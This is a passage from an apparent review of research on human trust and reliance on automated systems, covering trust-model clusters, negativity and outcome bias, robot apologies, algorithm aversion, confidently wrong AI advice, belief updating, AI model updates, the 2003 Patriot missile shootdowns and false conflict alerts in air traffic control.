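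| Trials in which they followed the detector blindly | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Trials in which they checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |

Putting the group averages into the model gives the predicted trust, the fall after a failure and the expected spread. These three figures describe any one person only roughly. The other figures come from Chung and Yang.

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three types among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses with a drone's advice. At each house, the drone recommended either walking straight in, which was fast but harmful if there was a threat inside, or first sending an armoured robot, which took about ten seconds. Oscillators reported more frustration afterwards than Bayesian decision makers did. Frustration may have made their trust more changeable,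 or both may have had some other cause, such as a run of bad advice.

The three experiments share an author and a method that almost guarantees the same types will appear, so finding them each time is weaker evidence than it looks. Sorting people by how low their trust is and how badly a model fits them tends to produce a low-trust group, a badly fitted group and everyone else.

Personality does not explain much about the types either. Chung and Yang measured 28 traits and attitudes and found significant differences between the groups on seven, when one or two would be expected by chance. Oscillators scored higher than both other groups on positive mood, for instance, but there were only 14 of them. A decision tree built on the seven traits put 70% of people in the right group. That is no more accurate than labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker, although the tree did identify the oscillators.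 In both this experiment and that of Bhat and colleagues, disbelievers were less extroverted than oscillators and expected less of automation from the outset.

### Whether the oscillators oscillate

People count as oscillators if their ratings are far from the model's predictions. The clustering does not test for the regular swing that the name suggests, so the group could include someone whose trust collapsed halfway through and never recovered, or someone who moved the slider carelessly.

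The model explains almost none of the movement in the oscillators' ratings. With the group's average values, a failure lowers an oscillator's predicted trust by about 0.005, compared with 0.003 for a Bayesian decision maker. Over 100 trials with a detector that is right 66% of the time, predicted trust begins and ends at about 0.52. The oscillators' actual ratings typically differed from the predictions by 0.243, or about a quarter of the scale. The model includes this variation as noise, with a spread about seven times as wide as the first group's.

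This happens because the sum α+β determines both how quickly predicted trust moves and how widely ratings should scatter around the prediction. The model can fit widely scattered ratings only with a small sum. The weights must then be small too, because larger weights would increase the sum and shrink the expected scatter as the session went on. The oscillators' tiny w_f therefore doesn't show that they ignored failures. Someone whose trust dropped 40 points after every failure and recovered after the next success could end up with similar values, because the model cannot represent a reaction that wears off.

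The swings might then be strong but brief reactions to the detector, which a model with a shorter memory could capture. They might also be reactions to events that the researchers did not score as successes or failures. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that trust in a robot also shifts between failures, for example as the robot comes closer or as people lose track of what is going on. This is a proposal, but one experiment suggests how a single score for each task could miss such shifts. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024), a version of the Beta model that updates during a task showed estimated trust falling as a robot approached an obstacle too fast. The robot went on to complete the task, so a model that updated only at the end recorded a success.

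Few researchers have tried to model the fluctuations. In *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions*, Bruza (2025) uses the mathematics of quantum random walks, with a rule for how trust evolves that depends on the type of interaction that has just taken place. Bruza calls the approach promising, but a better description of fluctuating ratings would not show what causes them.

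The feedback loop between trust and reliance can't be the cause in Chung and Yang's experiment, because reliance had no effect on the failures that participants saw. The researchers fixed the failures in advance, as Lee and Moray had done at the plant, and participants learned of each one straight away, whether or not they had checked. The same is true of Guo and Yang's data and of Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment. These studies show how people respond to successes and failures, but not how a closed loop behaves.

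The study by Bhat and colleagues is a partial exception, because their drone used its estimate of the person's trust when choosing what to recommend. Trust could therefore affect the quality of later advice, but through the drone's planning rather than how closely the person checked.

It is also unclear whether the oscillators' behaviour changed with their trust ratings. They followed the detector blindly in 40% of trials, against 42% for the first group, and the two groups' total scores were almost identical, so on average their changeable trust did not hurt their performance. But these figures cover a whole session, so someone who checked nothing for 20 trials and everything for the next 20 would look the same as someone who checked every other trial. Chung and Yang recorded both trust and checking on each trial, so their data could show whether each person's checking changed with their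 trust.

A fitted model that shows no growing swings in trust is poor evidence against them, since the fitting method may have ruled them out. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* fitted its equations to data from 51 people and required the equations to be stable, so departures from the steady level could persist or fade but not grow, whatever the data showed.

### Why a failure moves trust further than a success

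Yang and colleagues also measured the size of the negativity bias and what changes it in their picture-recognition experiment. Participants first saw 150 pictures. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received an automated aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. Because participants answered before seeing the advice, the researchers knew whether each person would have been right without it. The table gives the average change in trust on a 100-point scale.

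| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When people were right at first and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 3.7 points if they kept their answer and by 5.0 if they switched to the aid's, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. They found it only when the aid was wrong; when it was right, trust did not rise significantly more if people's final answer was also right. The researchers suggest that people may protect their self-esteem by undervaluing help that they needed.

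Changes in trust also depended on whether the person's own answer was right, which the researchers call a contrast effect. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a person's wrong answer, but by only 1.2 when the person already had the right one. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the person had known the answer (by 5.0 points, against 4.2 when they had not), but this difference was only marginally significant.

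If the contrast effect also occurs at work, it could slow recovery from underreliance. A payments clerk who has gone back to working out every payment by hand will usually already have the right answer when the agent produces it. Each of the agent's successes would then raise the clerk's trust less than if the clerk had needed the help.

The negativity bias may involve less bias than its name implies. In the Beta model, someone who gives successes and failures equal weight still reacts more strongly to failures whenever their trust is above half. At a trust of 75 out of 100, for example, a failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it, because there is more room to fall than to rise. In the experiment, wrong advice moved people's trust 2.6 times as far as correct advice when their own answer was wrong, and 3.1 times as far when it was right. Average trust at the end was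 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, so someone who gave successes and failures equal weight would have produced ratios of roughly this size.

The fitted weights are a better test, and the results are mixed. In their original data, Guo and Yang found that failures generally had more weight than successes. Among the 91 Bayesian decision makers in the later experiment, the average weight was slightly higher for successes (2.21 against 1.88), so their stronger reaction to failures comes entirely from their fairly high trust. The disbelievers gave failures 15 times the weight of successes, which does seem to be a bias.

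Trust can stay level on average even when each failure lowers it more than each success raises it. If a system is right 80% of the time, four small rises can balance each large fall. A plot of a person's trust ratings would then show sudden drops and gradual climbs, and someone who saw only a short stretch could easily mistake it for a cycle.

### Apologies and repeated failures

Designers have tried to limit the fall in trust by having robots apologise. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks in one task and counted bricks in storage in another. In each task the robot succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, and then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each step.

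In the fetching task, average trust rose from 65.3 out of 100 before people had met the robot to 76.5 after the success. It fell to 57.0 after the failure and returned to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, average trust was 74.2 after the success, 54.1 after the failure and 61.8 after the apology. Plotted one after the other, the two tasks look like an oscillation because the researchers scripted a success, a failure and an apology in each. The data show how quickly trust follows events, but not whether it would keep swinging without them.

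After the failed delivery, agreement that the robot met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41. Every participant then heard the apology, so there is no way to tell how much trust would have recovered without it. The answers suggest that it mainly affected how people felt about the robot, since scores for friendliness and communication recovered strongly but those for competence and consistency recovered only partly. An apology does not make the next delivery more likely to succeed. It can improve calibration if a failure has pushed trust too low, but otherwise it risks restoring trust that the robot's performance does not justify.

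Naderi and colleagues also asked whether participants would give the robot another chance at a similar task, which is closer to measuring reliance than a trust rating is. After one failure 90% said yes, but after two only 63% did. Average trust after the two apologies differed by less than four points, so many people's willingness to use the robot seems to have changed more than the ratings suggest. Some of those who refused said two errors in two simple tasks were too many for construction work.

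The effect of repeated failures looks different in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026). The 54 participants solved six puzzles with a robot arm that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, but did not change significantly after the second and third. This fits the idea that people adjust their expectations once and then keep them steady.

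The timing of the questionnaires makes this less certain. Participants rated the robot after the first puzzle and after each one with a failure, but not after the error-free third and fifth puzzles. Their ratings would be the same whether trust stayed level between failures or recovered each time and fell again.

Trust did not differ significantly between people who saw the robot repeat one kind of failure and those who saw three different kinds, although people thought it less intelligent after a second failure of a new kind. When the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged that something had gone wrong than if it carried on in silence. One participant said the silent version left them "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". A vague admission with a request for help worked about as well as a full explanation followed by a correction. Acknowledgement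 made no reliable difference when the robot froze, perhaps because many people took the pause for normal processing.

An admission like this also tells people which piece to check. A promise to do better is riskier. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot promised to improve and then failed again. Trust fell further than it did when the robot had not responded to its first failure. Such a promise can make swings in trust larger even if the robot's reliability never changes, because it raises expectations just before the next failure.

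## AI advisers that make a confident mistake

When an AI adviser confidently gives a wrong answer, people's reliance on it might dip briefly, drop permanently or start to swing. The robot experiments relied heavily on trust ratings, which don't establish which of these happens. Researchers studying AI advisers have more often recorded what people do with each piece of advice, such as how much money they bet on it.

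### Choosing the worse forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied why people choose human forecasters over more accurate statistical models. In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers forecasting how well business students had done. Some saw 15 of a model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. They all then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

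People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not, although it was more accurate than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. A repeat of that study with 1,036 participants had the same result. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. The two groups hardly differed in their confidence in their own forecasts.

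Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, so these results do not show that one mistake is enough to make people reject a model. The model's forecasts for the students were off by about 23 percentile points on average, so losing some confidence in it may have been a reasonable correction of high expectations, but choosing an even worse forecaster was not. Each person also made only one choice, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have returned to the model later.

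Later research made algorithm aversion look less general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies that tried to reconcile the two findings. According to MIT Sloan, the meta-analysis found that people favour AI when they think it more capable than a person and the task does not call for a personal approach. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covered 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, which depended strongly on context. Both meta-analyses concern general preferences, so they provide little evidence about what happens after an error.

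Experiments with repeated decisions are more relevant. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had 87 people make a series of forecasts and found no aversion immediately after bad advice. Their estimates suggest that people gave the algorithm more weight over time, but a study this small could have missed a brief dip. *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* followed 427 people who predicted exchange rates or temperatures over nine days with an inaccurate algorithm. The engineers among them used it less and less, which is a sensible response to inaccurate advice.

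People's beliefs about errors may affect how long a drop in trust lasts. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. Someone who assumes this has little reason to try an algorithm again after it makes an error.

### Five confidently wrong answers

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested how a short run of confident mistakes affects users' trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and immediately learned whether they had won or lost. The researchers made up the questions, so nobody could know or look up the answers, and the stated confidence was the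 only useful clue.

On ordinary questions, the simulated AI's stated confidence was a good clue to whether its answer was right. The AI was right 70% of the time, with a stated confidence of 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. Someone who judged an answer right whenever the confidence was at least 45% would have been correct about 91% of the time. One group saw only ordinary questions. Another group saw ten ordinary questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with a stated confidence of 70–100%, and then 45 more ordinary questions.

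After the five wrong answers, people bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the group that never saw those answers. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the other group, and earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared each person's bets before and after the wrong answers and found a drop of 1.4 cents.

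They also varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | People | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 27 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 39 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 30 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 30 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 30 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

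A single wrong answer lowered bets by about half a cent, which was not statistically significant. With only 27 people in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Five wrong answers clearly lowered bets, which had not recovered by the end of the experiment.

By then, people who had seen five wrong answers were judging the AI almost as well as those who had seen none, so they seem to have learned that its stated confidence was useful again. But they still bet less, which cost them money because a correct bet won as much as a wrong one lost. Their caution resembles underreliance, although people could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a low bet shows distrust of the AI's stated confidence more than of its answers.

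The whole session took 6.7 minutes on average, so the 45 questions after the mistakes took about five minutes. The experiment therefore can't show whether the drop would last longer than that. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses, as with a search engine, might soften such reactions.

Participants also trusted the AI less on types of question where it had made no unusual mistakes. When the researchers mixed trivia and mathematics questions and put the confident errors in only one type, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other.

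### When following the advice backfires

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, looked more closely at how one result affects the next decision. Their 1,511 participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. After seeing predictions from an AI that was about 79% accurate, they could revise their estimates. Some saw an explanation of the predictions, and some learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second date.

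Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If someone's first estimate is 40%, the AI's is 80% and the final one is 60%, the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely.

Learning the outcomes raised the average weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both of the study's experiments, while explanations had no reliable effect. Outcome feedback also made people's responses more extreme. The share of estimates that went past the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from the AI's rose from 3% to 7%. Ahn and colleagues call going past the AI's estimate "overshooting", but the term here describes a single decision, not an overshoot in reliance over time.

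When people followed the AI and then learned that their own first estimate had been better, they gave its advice less weight on the next couple and made larger errors. Participants who did not see the outcomes showed no such drop in reliance. This could be one half of a swing, in which people rely too much on one prediction and too little on the next. However, Ahn and colleagues found the effect in an exploratory analysis that looked only one decision ahead. Reliance might have returned to normal afterwards, stayed low or risen above its old level.

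Bad advice affected people more if they had followed it, which resembles the outcome bias in Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment. This is further evidence that heavy reliance raises the gain of the feedback loop.

### The belief update gate

For trust to swing, people would also have to change their beliefs enough to overshoot. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much people's beliefs changed after each result. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks, in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when finding grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

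Each task had ten trials, for 7,200 in all. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Biswas and colleagues compared these reports with Bayesian updating. Before each task, participants had also said what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. From this, the researchers estimated S, the number of past observations that a person's starting belief was worth. The Bayesian rule is the Beta model from the drone experiments, with starting totals that add up to S and both weights set to 1. For someone who starts at 0.80 with S = 10, the totals are 8 and 2, so one wrong answer should lower the belief to 8/11, or about 0.73. Participants' reports moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under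 this rule.

In August 2026, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that this average was misleading. Participants left their reported belief unchanged on 67.3% of trials, and when they did change it, the change was close to what the rule recommends. The researchers therefore treat updating as two steps. The first, which they call the belief update gate, determines whether evidence changes a report, and the second determines how far the report moves.

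| Reports included | Change relative to the Bayesian rule | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.494 | 0.405–0.586 |
| Excluding sequences best described as unchanging | 0.682 | 0.590–0.792 |
| Only sequences with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.617–0.835 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.831–1.081 |

Surprising results were more likely to change a report. In a logistic regression, the odds of a change were 3.79 times as high when the result was as far as possible from the person's belief as when it matched exactly. In a second regression, limited to reports that changed, reports after a right answer and after a wrong one differed by about 19 points among people with the same prior belief.

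Biswas and colleagues also compared models of each person's ten reports on a task. Among the 13 models that could generate a whole sequence, the most successful was one in which the belief never changes. It fitted 35.5% of sequences best. Next, with 26.1%, came a model in which good and bad news have different learning rates, α:

new belief = old belief + α·(result − old belief)

Here the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model in which people ignore evidence until it would move their belief past a threshold was the best fit in 5.0% of cases, and the ordinary Bayesian rule in only 0.9%. These shares are rough, because when the researchers simulated data from the three leading models, their method identified the right one only 60%, 40% and 48% of the time respectively. The method also favours simple models when there are only ten reports to fit.

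In the threshold model, inertia could be mistaken for overreaction. Suppose the person who started at 0.80 ignores any change smaller than 0.10. The first wrong answer implies a belief of 0.73, so the person still reports 0.80. A second wrong answer implies 0.67, and the reported belief drops straight to that level. An observer might attribute the whole drop to the second error, when the person was reacting to both. The drop is not an overreaction, because the new report matches the belief that the evidence implies.

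This inertia tends to prolong people's current level of reliance. But it also adds to the delay in the feedback loop, as does the slow revision of opinions that Lee and See describe. A gate could therefore make overshoot more likely when errors take time to surface, even if people eventually change their beliefs by the right amount.

The changed reports show no sign that people overreacted on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because looking only at changed reports makes people appear more responsive than they are. Some people may also have reacted too much and others too little.

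People may also leave a report unchanged when their belief has changed, because they round their answers, ignore small changes or get tired of moving a slider. Those who never changed a report had seen results just as surprising as everyone else's, but by the end of a task their beliefs were 29.5 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for the rest.

Data on people's behaviour would help to distinguish inertia from reporting habits. In the original analysis, people were more likely to let the AI answer when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in themselves. But the reanalysis did not test whether people changed how often they let the AI answer while their reported belief stayed the same.

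### What the trial-by-trial records show about cycles

Several of these studies measured reliance repeatedly, which is the first requirement for detecting a cycle. Dhuliawala and colleagues recorded a judgement and a bet on each of 60 questions. Ahn and colleagues measured the weight of advice on each of ten scored estimates, and Leffrang and colleagues tracked it from one decision to the next. Biswas and colleagues recorded the decision to delegate on each of 30 trials. Dietvorst and colleagues, however, recorded only one choice per person.

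None of these studies reports reliance repeatedly rising above and falling below a steady level. In the betting game, average bets fell after the confident mistakes and stayed low, though individual bets could still have swung up and down at different times. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study had only ten trials before the AI's accuracy changed with the next task, which is too few to establish a cycle.

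Researchers still sometimes describe swings as familiar behaviour. Discussing their original experiment, Biswas and colleagues write that users often "oscillate between over- and under-reliance". They did not test for this, and slow updating would usually make it less likely. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) opens with a developer who relies on a coding assistant, grows cautious after errors and relaxes as it proves reliable again. The example is plausible, but the paper has no data on how often this happens.

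The three experiments with scripted or fixed AI advice also controlled when the AI was wrong, so an unnoticed change in its reliability cannot explain the results. But as in Lee and Moray's plant, people saw the same errors however much they relied on the system, and they got feedback immediately. The experiments are fairly good evidence that a confident mistake does not start a cycle under those conditions, though they cannot rule one out where people discover errors late or stop seeing the AI's work.

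### When the adviser changes

People learn where an adviser is strong or weak as well as how accurate it is overall, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that updating to a more accurate AI can worsen the combined performance of person and AI if the new version makes mistakes where the old one didn't.

Suppose the payments agent handles 80 domestic and 20 foreign payments. It gets every domestic payment right and every foreign one wrong, so the clerk checks only the foreign payments and catches every error. An update then raises the agent's accuracy from 80% to 90%. The agent now gets every foreign payment right but ten domestic ones wrong. If the clerk still checks only the foreign payments, ten bad payments go out where none did before. The clerk is now overrelying on the agent for domestic payments and underrelying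 on it for foreign ones, even though the clerk's overall trust hasn't changed.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem as compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, compatibility is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. They propose training new versions with an extra penalty for errors that the old version did not make, which can lower accuracy somewhat but gives users fewer unexpected errors.

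There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 about how people react when the language model they use is updated. Biswas and colleagues' experiment offers a partial comparison, because the assistant's accuracy changed whenever participants moved to a new task. A person whose belief in the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief about 3 points higher, although the first task gave no useful information about the second. Expectations of an old model may carry over to a new version in the same way, perhaps more strongly because the work stays the same.

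The closest longer-term evidence comes from *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a doctoral thesis on repeated use of AI advice. One of its experiments changed an AI's performance on a delivery-planning task over four sessions in two weeks, and another compared early and late errors in legal decisions. Across the thesis, people did not always adapt well when the AI's performance changed. Some early experiences anchored their behaviour and led to temporary overreliance or underreliance, and trust and reliance changed differently over time.

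The thesis also found that people tolerated errors more as they got to know a system. This tolerance can help them recover from an isolated mistake, but after an update it could also lead them to dismiss early signs that the system now fails in different situations.

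## Missile crews and air traffic controllers after system failures

In the experiments with AI advisers, participants risked a few cents on each answer and decided for themselves how far to follow the advice. Missile crews and air traffic controllers may use the same system for years, and its failures can kill people. Their superiors can also change how they use the system, whatever the crews and controllers think of it. Commanders restricted the US Patriot missile system after it shot down a British aircraft in 2003. After it also shot down a US aircraft, its crews lost their authority to fire. Air traffic controllers often get false alarms, but a study of nearly 500 alerts found little sign that they had stopped responding to true ones.

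### How the US Army came to trust Patriot

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army's use of automatic mode changed.

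The firing rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it can mistake friendly aircraft for threats. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Hawley says the Army came home full of confidence, grew complacent and placed unwarranted trust in automatic mode. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot had not shot any down. The Army went on to reduce its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training, and for 12 years no accident forced the Army to respond.

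### The two shootdowns

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. Late on 22 March 2003, as a Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, a Patriot battery's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both people in the Tornado.

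The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Trust was only one cause of the Tornado's loss. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, given the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery lacked one set of codes for recognising friendly aircraft, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A more sceptical battery crew could have waited, but would have had little other information to check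 the computer's classification against.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found the same problem with training. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights. It engaged all nine missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so.

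A system can seem almost perfectly reliable and still be risky to obey. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 friendly flights, so a crew could watch aircraft pass for a long time without seeing a serious mistake. But Hawley notes that two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Although that rate comes from very few cases, it is more relevant to someone deciding whether to fire.

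After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted someone to check again before each shot.

In April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, its seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot died.

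The standby order had changed how crews used Patriot, but no one had made sure that everyone understood the consequences. With the launchers on standby and the system in automatic mode, an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. The tactical director either did not know this or did not remember it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

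### A change imposed by command

The US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm because no more missiles came, but it would have left troops exposed to a kind of attack that Patriot had handled well.

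This apparent swing from overreliance to underreliance is poor evidence that anyone's trust changed. The Army had trained its crews to trust the system, while a different service imposed the ban, and crews had to obey it however much they trusted the system. The published findings include no measurements of the crews' trust before or after the shootdowns.

The pattern also occurred only once, with one rise and one fall over about two decades. The Army avoided automatic mode in 1984 and relied on it after 1991, and its crews lost their authority to fire in 2003. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place 14 years later, in 2017.

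The Army may have had good reason to keep the restriction on crews firing on their own authority. According to Hawley, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Crews under the restriction cannot show in combat that their judgement has improved, which might suggest lock-in, but the Army could still learn from tests.

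Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that Patriot is not always right. It increased oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like the shootdowns in training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because the crew cannot tell when to intervene.

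Hawley recommends building crews' trust in Patriot gradually through experience, so that they learn which situations call for more scrutiny. This would calibrate trust better than a general rise or fall would. Hawley doesn't want crews to distrust the system in general, because operators who supervised each shot too closely could be overwhelmed in an attack by many missiles at once. Hawley's account of the later years rests on personal observation and gives no counts of incidents, so it is weaker evidence than the findings on training before the war, which both inquiries support.

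### Compliance and reliance on silence

False alarms and missed threats affect people in different ways. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) uses Meyer's 2001 distinction between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent. Reliance usually has a broader meaning, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second term.

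Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), illustrate compliance and reliance with a fire alarm. People with high compliance leave the building as soon as it sounds, while those with high reliance take its silence to mean that there is no fire. Frequent false alarms make people leave more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. If the alarm misses a fire, people have reason to start looking for smoke themselves.

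Designers can trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how easily the alarm goes off. Wickens and Colcombe tested this with student pilots who had to keep a cursor on target while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. An imperfect alert helped them spot these conflicts. It was right 75% of the time in two successive experiments, but the researchers set it to go off more easily in the second. The table covers the simple version of the alert, which either sounded or stayed silent.

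| | Less sensitive alert | More sensitive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 36 | 42 |
| Conflicts missed | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Correct silences | 24 | 18 |
| Chance that an alarm was right | 78% | 72% |
| Chance that silence was right | 71% | 82% |

Each alert made 20 errors in 80 cases. The more sensitive alert's alarms were slightly less likely to be right, but its silence was much more reliable. The pilots complied less with the more sensitive alert, but they did better at the cursor task and distinguished conflicts from safe passes more accurately. This fits the idea that they did not need to watch the traffic display while the alert was silent. However, the alerts were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have affected the results.

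More than half of the cases in these experiments were conflicts, but conflicts are rare in real air traffic, so even a good alert can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pairs of aircraft are on course to come too close. The alert detects nine of them and sounds for 20 of the 990 safe pairs. About 69% of its alarms are false, but it misses only one conflict among the 971 pairs for which it stays silent. A controller could reasonably doubt each alarm and still find the system valuable.

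In 2003, Patriot engaged every ballistic missile that threatened the areas it was defending, so crews had good reason to rely on it when it reported no missiles. They had less reason to comply when it reported a threat. A single trust rating would have combined these two judgements, though they called for different levels of trust.

People can lose some trust in both an alarm system's alarms and its silence even if all its errors are of one type. Ruskin and colleagues describe three experiments in which false alarms greatly reduced compliance with alarms and somewhat reduced reliance on silence, while misses greatly reduced reliance and somewhat reduced compliance.

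### False conflict alerts at US air traffic centres

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when their computers predict that two aircraft will soon come closer than the rules allow. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested for a cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, the researchers checked whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response, how long the response took and whether the aircraft came too close.

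Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. If controllers had learned to ignore alerts, those at facilities with more false alerts should have left more true alerts unanswered or responded to them more slowly. Wickens and colleagues found neither, and those facilities did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close. They concluded that the cry-wolf effect "appeared to be absent". Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

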